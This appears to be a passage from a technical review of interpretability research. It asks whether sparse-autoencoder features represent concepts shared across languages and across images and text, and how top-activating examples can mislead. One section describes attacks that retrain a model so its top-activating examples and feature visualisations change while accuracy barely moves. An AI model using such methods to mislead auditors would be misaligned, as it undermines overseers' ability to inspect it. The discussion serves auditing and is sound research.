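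Kaushik and colleagues support their method with a proof that every split dictionary has an unsplit alternative, as long as each picture's embedding has a positive cosine with its caption's. The proof also shows that shared firing requires little, because a positive cosine means at least one of the picture's features overlaps in direction with one of the caption's. The proof uses the picture's feature for the overlapping part of the caption's feature, adds a new feature for the rest, and repeats this for every pair.

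The resulting dictionary can have up to one extra feature for each picture-caption pair in the data. The construction doesn't require the picture and caption to share a concept. A brand name that appears in both would be enough if it made their embeddings slightly similar.

### One concept, two directions

The remedy assumes that the model represents a concept the same way in pictures and in text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this assumption by training one dictionary on pictures and another on captions, so that neither could merge the two. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each dictionary, whose strengths had a correlation of at least 0.6 across matched pictures and captions. For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between their directions, which is 1 minus the cosine and is zero for identical directions.

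Two dictionaries never agree exactly, even when trained on the same data, so the researchers also compared pairs trained on the same modality from different random starting points.

| Dictionaries compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Pictures and pictures | 0.168 |
| Text and text | 0.170 |
| Pictures and text | 0.560 |

The gap between pictures and text is more than three times the gap that chance in training produces. But the mean distance was smaller, below 0.3, among pairs in which both features ranked in the most stable 5% of their dictionaries. Some of the 0.56 distance may therefore reflect features that the dictionaries estimate poorly.

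Correlation over matched pairs has the same weakness as the bridge score. If it paired an image feature for waves with a text feature for "surfboard", a difference in direction would not be surprising. To address this, Lee and colleagues used the objects that people had marked in COCO photographs. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image feature that best picked out photographs containing the object and, separately, the text feature that best picked out captions mentioning it. The mean distance between the two features was still 0.511.

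They suggest that contrastive training may be responsible. The similarity between a picture and its caption depends most on features that are active often and strongly, so training may align these well and neglect the rarer ones. If that is right, a result for a famous landmark need not hold for an obscure one.

A distance of 0.56 means a cosine of 0.44. A feature that measures activity along the text direction would then pick up 44% of any activity along the picture direction, which could be enough to make it fire. So a dictionary trained only on text, like Claude 3 Sonnet's, could contain a feature that fires on photographs even if the model represents photographs along a different direction. Lee and colleagues measured only CLIP-like models, and the angle between the two directions could be larger or smaller in a language model.

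Different directions also change what the group-sparse loss does. Lee and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a single concept whose two directions have length 1 and cosine $\rho$. If its strength is always 1, keeping two features costs $2\lambda$ and leaves no error. One merged feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, costs $\lambda\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and leaves a total error of $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.44$, the losses are

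$$\text{separate: } 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{merged: } 0.56+1.2\lambda$$

Merging gives the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is between 0.7 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the loss is lowest when neither feature fires. Both thresholds are proportional to the concept's strength, so weaker features merge at a lower $\lambda$. The $\lambda$ of 0.05 that Kaushik and colleagues used with CLIP is not directly comparable, because each of their embeddings is a sum of up to 32 features. Above the first threshold, the dictionary merges two directions that are separate in the model, only because someone labelled the picture and the caption as a pair.

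### Finding shared features or making them

A milder remedy might reveal shared features without creating any. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that a concept pictures and text really share should be equally active in both, on average. They add a small reward, with a weight of about 0.0001, for giving a picture and its caption similar features.

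To check that the reward doesn't create false features, the researchers made artificial embeddings from concepts they had chosen. In one version, each shared concept had a different direction in each modality, and the dictionaries recovered the concepts equally well with and without the reward. In the other version, the directions were identical, and the reward raised the features' accuracy in matching the true concepts from 0.29 to 0.52.

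This is reassuring about merging, but in both versions of the test, each artificial picture and its caption contained exactly the same concepts. The test never included two different concepts that tend to occur together, like waves and surfboards, so it can't show whether the reward would confuse them.

In CLIP and five related models, when the dictionaries were trained with the reward, features that fire on both pictures and captions accounted for most of the match between them. Removing all the features that fire on only one modality closed the modality gap. This barely affected retrieval in five of the models, but it lowered recall by 0.125 in the smallest CLIP model. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features connect pictures to captions, and explicitly reject the view of Papadimitriou and colleagues that pairs of single-modality features do so.

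Yet the ordinary dictionaries, trained without the reward, reconstructed the embeddings about as well. For the smallest CLIP model, they explained 86% of the variance, compared with 84% for dictionaries trained with the reward. Two dictionaries can thus describe the same embeddings almost equally well but differ in whether their important features are multimodal, so the number of multimodal features depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

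A dictionary that never learns from pairs would be better evidence. The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) comes close, since its loss doesn't use matched pairs. It picks features one at a time, finding the one that best fits the embedding, subtracting that feature's contribution, and then repeating the search on what remains. On CLIP embeddings, it still learned many features with modality scores in the middle of the range, where ordinary autoencoders have few. The researchers suspect that the early steps remove whatever marks an embedding as a picture or a text, so that later steps can find the content the two share.

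Shared features can appear without any pairing in the dictionary's training, which is a good sign, but their importance is less clear. Dhimoïla and colleagues used the same one-at-a-time design. Without their reward, the two-sided features in the smallest CLIP model accounted for only about a third as much of the match between pictures and captions as the one-sided features did.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two dictionaries separate and linking their features afterwards by correlation over matched pairs. They compared this method with versions of both remedies. For each of the 65 object categories, they checked whether the best image feature and the best text feature were the same feature or, in their method, a linked pair. They also measured how often a photograph's features matched its own caption best.

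| Method | Categories matched, out of 65 | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, ordinary training | 16 | 6.1% |
| With the reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 18 | 4.7% |
| With the group-sparse loss | 5 | 7.1% |
| Two dictionaries, linked afterwards | 29 | 16.0% |

The group-sparse loss, which is meant to make features fire on both modalities, produced the fewest categories in which the same feature was the best detector of the object in both. This is a strict test, since a dictionary may have several good features for dogs. The comparison also applied the loss to a different type of autoencoder than Dhimoïla and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that the loss creates much of the extra shared firing rather than revealing features that were already shared. Linking features after training avoids this problem because it doesn't change them, although it can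 still link the wrong ones.

A more direct check would be to remove every pair about bridges from the dictionary's training data. If a remedy still produced a feature that fires on both photographs of bridges and the word "bridge", the link must already have been in the model.

### Language models with an adapter

Chatbots that accept pictures usually work differently from CLIP. As Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) explain in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, developers typically take a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into one list of numbers per patch, and connect it to a language model. The simplest connection is a single learned matrix:

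$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b}$$

The vision encoder's output for a patch is $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of numbers as long as the one the language model takes for each token. The weights $\mathbf{W}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ form the *adapter*. A developer can train the adapter on captioned pictures by adjusting $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ until the language model predicts the caption when given the picture.

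If the language model learned only from text and the developer freezes it while training the adapter, captions cannot have created a link inside it, because all its features existed before it received a picture. A feature for bridges that fires on a photograph is the same one that fired on text, and the later layers process its activity with the same weights. This is better evidence for a shared concept than anything in a joint embedding space, where both networks learned from captions throughout.

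It is still unclear whether the adapter learned a general correspondence between the two representations or many separate links, such as one from photographs of bridges to the direction for bridges and another for dogs. An adapter made of a single matrix is more likely to learn the general correspondence, because it must use the same weights for every concept. An adapter with several layers has more room for exceptions.

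Developers often go on to train the language model on pictures too, and then the argument no longer holds. Liao and colleagues used one dictionary for image patches and text tokens to study Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes pictures and text. The inputs that activated a feature were much less alike for pictures than for text, with average scores of 0.492 and 0.869 at layer 15. For instance, a feature for park benches also fired on grass. The researchers attribute this to similar visual texture, but benches often stand on grass, so co-occurrence within the pictures could have contributed.

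They then trained the dictionary to treat neighbouring, related patches as one region. The proportion of features with matching explanations for pictures and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5. Language models wrote those explanations from examples that strongly activated each feature and judged whether they matched, so the figure depends on how well those examples represent the feature.

Some newer designs train for shared features directly. *SAVERA* (2026) connects a vision model to a language model, without changing either, by training the features of the adapted image to match features derived from its caption. Shared firing in such a system is a sign that the training worked, so it isn't evidence that the two models already shared the concept.

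A developer could also leave bridges out of the captioned pictures used to train the simpler adapters, then check whether photographs of bridges activate the language model's existing bridge feature. If they did, that would point to a general correspondence between images and text, since separate links could not produce it. However, many systems use CLIP's vision encoder, which has already learned from captions about bridges, so a clean test needs an encoder trained only on pictures.

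## Do models trained apart arrive at matching features?

If one model has read only English and another only German, neither can have learned to connect "bridge" with "Brücke" from seeing them together. Any match between the two models must come from patterns within each language. Likewise, a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text can't have learned from captions which words go with which pictures.

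Training one model on English and another on German keeps words from the two languages from occurring together, but it leaves other kinds of co-occurrence. English and German writers describe the same world, so the words for "bridge" and "river" appear near each other in both languages. The two training sets may also contain versions of the same novel or news report. These overlaps can't link English words to German ones inside either model, but they can make the models more alike. Leaked text is a bigger problem, because a German model trained on some English may have learned the links directly.

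### Comparing monolingual models

Besides testing shared tokens, Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. Models trained apart don't use the same numbers for the same thing, so the researchers looked for a rotation that would line them up. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the English model's representation of sentence $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the other model's representation of its translation, the *orthogonal Procrustes* method finds

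$$\mathbf{W}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W}=\mathbf{I}} \sum_i \|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_i\|^2$$

The condition under "min" lets $\mathbf{W}$ rotate or reflect the representations but not stretch them. The researchers fitted the rotation to 10,000 pairs of translated sentences, then used it to find translations of other sentences. They called the method's accuracy surprisingly good, though it fell short of the 95% that a system trained on millions of translations could reach. Measured by CKA, a similarity score that rotation doesn't affect, the separate models' representations were only slightly less similar than those of the two languages inside a bilingual model.

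These comparisons use whole words and sentences. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, set out a way to compare individual features. They would train a sparse autoencoder on each monolingual model, feed the models the same sentences in their own languages, and record how strongly each feature fires on each sentence. If feature $i$ in the English dictionary and feature $j$ in the German one fire on corresponding sentences, their correlation $C_{ij}$ will be high. An algorithm then gives every English feature one German partner so that the total correlation is as large as possible. The alignment score is the average over the $K$ matched pairs, which form the set $M$:

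$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} C_{ij}$$

The score needs a baseline because searching for the best partner produces correlations by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences and 10,000 features in each dictionary. Two unrelated features would typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$ in either direction, but the best of 10,000 candidates would reach about 0.12. Zhou and Salhan therefore propose shuffling the German sentences and repeating the matching. They also propose shuffling the features of one dictionary before matching, but this can't serve as a baseline because the matching would find the same partners in their new positions.

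*Linguistic Universals* is a research plan and reports no results. It predicts features for punctuation, numerals and structural markers in every language. Because these are common cues, matches between them would be weak evidence that features for a concept such as a bridge also match.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, by Zhou, Salhan and two colleagues, reports results for models' activations as a whole, without sparse autoencoders. They used small Goldfish models, each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text in one of nine languages. To check whether text in other languages had leaked into the training sets, they ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each set. It confidently labeled at most 0.1% of the lines in any non-English set as English, which would be about one megabyte of text. That seems too little to explain the results, although a classifier that labels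 whole lines can miss single foreign words.

For translated sentences, the average CKA between models was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. For individual words in context, it was only 0.38, compared with 0.03. Similarity rose with the amount of training text, and it also appeared among five larger models that different groups had built independently.

The researchers then tested whether one model could use another's activations. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and rotated its activations for "France" to fit the German model. They then put them into the German model in place of its activations for another country, a technique called *patching*. Across five languages, this made the capital of the substituted country more likely in 66% to 85% of cases. Random activations with similar statistics did so about half the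 time, and the receiving model's own activations did so 76% to 98% of the time.

The paper calls this flipping the prediction, but its measure requires only that the new answer becomes more likely, even if the old one still ranks first. The result is still impressive, because the researchers fitted the rotation to whole sentences and never adjusted it for countries or capitals.

### Pictures and text without captions

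*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on different data, and even different media, are converging on the same representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are both shadows of the same reality, and models can recover that reality from either.

To test this, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model found the ten pictures most similar to each picture, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to its caption. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of these neighbours that agree:

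$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$. The captions were used only to score the models, so the comparison could include vision models that had never trained on text. Better language models generally scored higher, but the top score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

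Their explanation for the convergence is itself based on co-occurrence. In an idealised world where pictures and text both record every event without losing information, they show that certain models learn to make the similarity of two events $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If boats and bridges occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, whether the data are images or text. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in real data. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in pictures gave roughly the same layout as arranging them by how often their names occur together in text.

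A match between separately trained models rules out the pairing of pictures with words as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out co-occurrence within each medium. Both models could place surfboards close to waves because the two appear together in photos and in text. That would raise the neighbour score even if neither model distinguished surfboards from waves well.

### Larger samples and better baselines

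Early follow-ups disagreed about how much the models shared. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found agreement across many vision and language models, including on subtle distinctions that people also make. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argued that most of the evidence was coarse and that fine differences of meaning were the real difficulty.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. With a fixed number of samples, CKA rises by chance as models get wider. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which raises the best score by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the procedure, including the choice of layers, and counted only similarity above what this produced. The correlation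 between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85, so they concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows a weakness of the neighbour score, which is that it depends on how many pictures and captions are in the collection. Among 1,024 candidates, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, but among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that processed the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the researchers counted the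 nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score for pictures and text held steady. The models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision as they improve on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human-written captions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise found that noise in single captions can change which language models appear most aligned.

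With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text networks. Two vision models or two language models scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten nearest neighbours, so the higher scores don't show that the models share finer distinctions.

### How much a fitted map can do

The neighbour score compares models as they are, whereas a fitted map changes one model's representations to suit the other's. A flexible map can create a match where none existed. If representations have 768 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can send 768 linearly independent vectors to any targets, so it could match "bridge" with "Käse" (cheese) as easily as with "Brücke".

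A rotation has less freedom because it preserves every angle. If "bridge" and "river" are 40 degrees apart in the English model, they stay 40 degrees apart after the rotation, so a rotation can fit many pairs well only if the two models already have similar arrangements. A rotation in 768 dimensions still has $768\times767/2\approx 295{,}000$ adjustable numbers, so a fair test uses pairs that were not used to fit it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* ran such a test, shown in the table, fitting maps on about 4,000 sentence pairs and testing them on about 1,000 others.

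| Map between the models | Adjustable numbers | Right translation found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% |
| Rotation | 295,000 | 88.7% |
| Any linear map, plus an offset | 591,000 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 1,181,000 | 80.9% |

The least flexible of the fitted maps found the most translations, which is good evidence that the arrangements are similar. But the match is far from exact. At a middle layer where retrieval worked best, the error left after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the activations in the four language pairs examined. With that much error, a sentence can still be closest to its translation, but a particular feature may have no counterpart.

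*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) comes closer to comparing individual concepts. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction inside a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in 19 image classifiers, which had never processed text. They then fitted a rotation from the word directions to the category directions, using fewer than 600 category names, and tested it on 120 others. They left categories closely related to the test categories out of the fitting. Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's activations raised the score of the matching category above almost all others. The match can't come from captions, but people had sorted the classifiers' training pictures into categories named by ordinary nouns, which may explain some of it.

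Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They prove that an exact linear map between two models requires every linear relation between concepts in one to hold in the other. If a vision model represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes, the language model must do so too. In their tests, language models ranked the right answer to an analogy in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. Since real analogies hold only approximately, these results count more against an exact map than against a useful one.

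They also joined vision models to language models and left a concept out of the paired training data. The combined model failed to recognise the concept even though both of its parts had learned it. This is essentially the same test as leaving bridges out of an adapter's training, and the result suggests that adapters may not learn a general correspondence. It doesn't necessarily contradict Murphy and Brostow, because a rough correspondence could be enough to push a classifier towards the right category but not to recognise a new object.

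### From separate models to one model

Researchers who match separate models have to supply the map between them. The German model can't use the English model's direction for "bridge" until a rotation, fitted on thousands of translations, converts it. If one feature inside a single model fires on both "bridge" and its German translation, no outside map is needed, and the later layers receive the same signal in both languages. A good match between separate models therefore doesn't show that a joint model would merge the two directions. Gaber and colleagues trained one model on two copies of English, and almost no facts passed between the copies even though their structures were similar.

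The evidence weakens the idea that a model must see each pair of words together. It also makes it more plausible that linking some words can align others, as seemed to happen in the experiment by Rooryck and colleagues. But the evidence can't show whether any particular feature is more than a link between two words.

The case for abstraction across pictures and text is strongest for broad categories. A feature for bridges in general could plausibly build on similarities between images and text. A feature for one particular bridge, such as the Golden Gate, probably depends more on captions, because models trained apart match much less closely on differences within a category.

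## How do top-activating examples mislead?

Comparing whole models can't show what a single feature responds to, so researchers usually read the feature's *top-activating examples*, the inputs from a dataset on which it fires most strongly, and choose a description that fits them. A large dictionary has too many features for people to describe, so a language model often writes the description, called an *automatic label*. Both methods can describe a feature's strongest firings well, but the invariance claim also covers its weaker firings and the inputs on which it should fire but doesn't.

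### From examples to labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure for labeling features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked, and asked it to describe the common pattern. They then scored each description by how accurately a language model could use it to tell excerpts on which the feature fires from excerpts on which it doesn't.

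A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but fitted weaker activations less well. Sampling from all activation strengths gave labels that covered more, though some were too broad to be informative. Scoring the labels only on strong examples would not have revealed this difference.

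Early scores for neuron labels had this weakness. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 also predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The test used five top-activating texts and five random ones for each neuron. More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

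Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these high-scoring neurons on new sentences. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the words and phrases it fired on fitted the label. They showed that a wrong label can easily get a high score, and the same argument applies to languages. Suppose a feature has the label "bridges in any language" but never fires on French. The five texts that activate it most strongly cannot reveal the error, so one of the five random texts would have to mention a bridge in French. If one text in 10,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.05%.

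### What the strongest firings leave out

Suppose a feature for bridges fires in both English and French, and 5% of its firings are French. If strength does not depend on language, the chance that the 20 strongest examples contain no French is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

More than a third of such features would look purely English. Templeton and colleagues printed five excerpts for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A set of five examples would contain no French 77% of the time. A page of English examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't fire on other languages.

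Top-activating examples can leave out much of what a feature responds to, even when firing strengths differ only slightly. Suppose half of a feature's firings are on French text and half on English. Their strengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 4 for French and 5 for English, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Firings included | Share that are French |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Strength above 5 | 24% |
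| Strength above 6 | 13% |
| Strength above 7 | 6% |
| Strength above 8 | 2% |

A strength of 7 is three standard deviations above the French mean but only two above the English one. About 0.135% of French firings and 2.275% of English firings are stronger than that, so the French share is

$$\frac{0.135}{0.135+2.275} \approx 0.06$$

In a dataset with 100,000 firings of this feature, the 20 strongest would mostly have strengths above 8.3. About 70% of the time, all 20 would be in English, even though the feature fires equally often in both languages.

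Top examples can also make a feature look more multilingual than it is. Suppose a dataset mentions bridges 1,000 times in English and 1,000 times in French, and the feature fires on 900 of the English mentions but only 100 of the French ones. If the firings are about equally strong, the top 20 will include at least one French example 88% of the time ($1-0.9^{20}$). A reader would see bridges in both languages but couldn't tell that the feature had missed 900 French mentions.

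Unrelated firings are even harder to find. Suppose 60% of a feature's firings are unrelated to bridges and have a mean strength of 2, while the rest are on bridges and have a mean of 5, again each with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one in 50,000 firings above a strength of 7 would be unrelated. The label would mention only bridges, yet the unrelated firings could still add to the Jaccard overlap between a paragraph and its translation, which doesn't depend on strength.

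### Whether weak firings matter

Templeton and colleagues were less worried about weak firings. They expected the weakest to carry little meaning, and had found that setting them to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

This is plausible for a single firing, since a firing at 8 contributes twice as much to the reconstruction as a firing at 4. But strong firings are rare. In the example where half the firings are French, firings above 7 supply only about 2% of the feature's total activation, while French firings of all strengths supply 44%. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss almost half of what the feature contributes. Weak firings also directly affect a monitor like the Qwen team's toxicity test, which flags a text if a chosen feature fires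 at any strength.

Many weak firings also have a recognisable meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They showed people and language models four excerpts on which a feature fired at similar strength and one on which it did not fire, and asked which was the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% with the strongest firings. The language models also did worse on weak firings, but still clearly beat chance. For the most interpretable features, their accuracy stayed above 75% even at the lowest strengths.

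### One neuron, several concepts

Top examples also depend on the dataset. Before sparse autoencoders were common, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from each dataset suggested a clear but different concept. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, characters took things such as a document or a business card out of a pocket or case.

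To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern among a direction's top examples didn't show that the direction was special.

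Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there.

The experiment used an old model's representations of whole sentences, so its rates may not apply to sparse autoencoder features. But the dataset problem still matters for comparisons between languages. If the English text comes from novels and the French text from parliamentary debates, a feature's top examples in the two languages may differ because of subject matter, even if the feature responds to both languages in the same way.

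### Changing the examples on purpose

It is possible to change a model's top examples while barely changing what it does. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, did this with AlexNet, an image classifier. They retrained it to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}}$$

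The first loss is small if the images that used to activate a unit most strongly no longer activate it. The second is small if the model's predictions stay the same, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. The researchers targeted the top ten images of every unit in one layer at once. New images replaced the original ones, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. In another version of the attack, they tried to make images they had chosen activate a unit most strongly.

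Accuracy could stay almost the same because it depends on all the images, and the attack targeted few of them. With ten top images for each of the layer's 256 units, it targeted at most 2,560 of about 1.3 million training images, or 0.2%.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) manipulated the pictures that researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They made the generation method produce the Mona Lisa, and they changed the pictures for a whole layer while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

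Both attacks show that a model can perform well even when its top-activating examples are uninformative, which matters to an auditor examining a model supplied by someone else. They don't suggest that published features are fakes, because both require someone to alter the model deliberately, and neither involved a language model or a sparse autoencoder.

### Reasoning features that followed vocabulary

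Features can also mislead without any tampering. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that seem to respond to reasoning. They compared excerpts from step-by-step solutions with excerpts from ordinary text, each up to 64 tokens long. They ranked features by *Cohen's d*, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the spread of its activations. From each of 22 configurations, which combined different models, layers and collections of reasoning text, they took the top 100 features.

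Reasoning text contains many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore". For each feature, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A feature that responds to reasoning itself should hardly react to this text. In every configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became at least slightly more active. The table combines the 14 configurations that used Gemma 3 models or a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1,400 candidate features.

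| Effect of the inserted words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible or not statistically significant | 26% |

The researchers further examined 248 features from the bottom row. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to and tried to write ordinary text that would activate it. It also paraphrased the reasoning excerpts that activated the feature most, trying to keep their meaning without activating the feature. It found counterexamples of both kinds and judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

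In the second test, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions for each feature, and a search that persistent might also find exceptions for features that few people dispute. Running the test on a feature for bridges would show how demanding it is. The excerpts may also have been too short to contain much reasoning. In the word test, the researchers inserted words in several ways and classified each feature by the strongest effect, which makes an effect more likely to appear by chance. They note that a model could spread reasoning over many features. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of finding reasoning features than against the idea that models represent reasoning.

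Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why dictionaries may favour simple cues. Suppose a reasoning text activates a direction for "wait" at strength 1. The reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but because people can express it in many ways, it is spread over 100 perpendicular directions at 0.1 each ($100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$). If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, the strength that minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sparsity penalty is

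$$z = \max\left(s-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the strength in the model. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the feature for "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 features go silent.

A dictionary could treat a concept that is worded many ways across languages the same way, keeping only a common cue such as a number or a name. But the calculation assumes that the model has no single direction for the concept. If the model has one, as it would under the shared-concept explanation, the dictionary can keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait".

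### Scoring a feature on the sentences that selected it

Statisticians call a related error *circular analysis*, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) defines it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a brain region responded equally to two conditions, but a significant difference appeared when the same data were used both to locate the region and to measure its response. Using independent data to locate the region removed the distortion.

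Someone searching for multilingual features can make this mistake by choosing features that fire on both versions of some sentences and then reporting how often they do so on those same sentences. Suppose each of a million features fires on a random 10% of short texts in each language, with no connection between the languages. The chance that a feature fires on both versions of two texts is

$$(0.1 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.0001$$

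About 100 features would pass by luck. On the two texts used to select them, they would fire in both languages every time. On new texts, when they fired on the English version, they would fire on the French one only 10% of the time.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to avoid this problem, because its description came from English examples and the Wikipedia sentences served as a separate check. Reporting a shortlist of features from a large dictionary is riskier. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that testing thousands of features produces false discoveries, and that neither reading top examples nor scoring labels controls their number.

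Testing on new text also shows how little evidence there is for some features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected features on one part of its text and judged them on another. The 12 features that first looked most selective had top tokens that appeared only 3 to 29 times in the new text, too few for the planned experiment.

### Better samples and their cost

Each remedy exposes only some of these errors.

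| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample at all activation strengths | Weak firings in another language or on another subject | Some labels become too broad |
| Sample each language separately | Firings that the main language crowds out | Rare features need much more text |
| Use several datasets | Patterns that exist in only one dataset | Each language needs comparable texts |
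| Test close counterexamples | Firing on a related topic or a cue | Someone has to find or write them |
| Score on new sentences | Features that passed by luck | Fewer sentences remain for choosing features |
| Count misses as well as false alarms | Silence where the feature should fire | Each language needs new text about the concept |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these methods. The researchers labelled each feature using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. They then scored the labels on separate articles, using examples from across the range and up to 50 texts on which the feature was silent but another feature with a similar direction fired. These close counterexamples matter because texts chosen at random are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, as EleutherAI notes. Almost any label for a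 bridge feature would separate texts about bridges from recipes, but separating them from texts about tunnels or ferries is harder.

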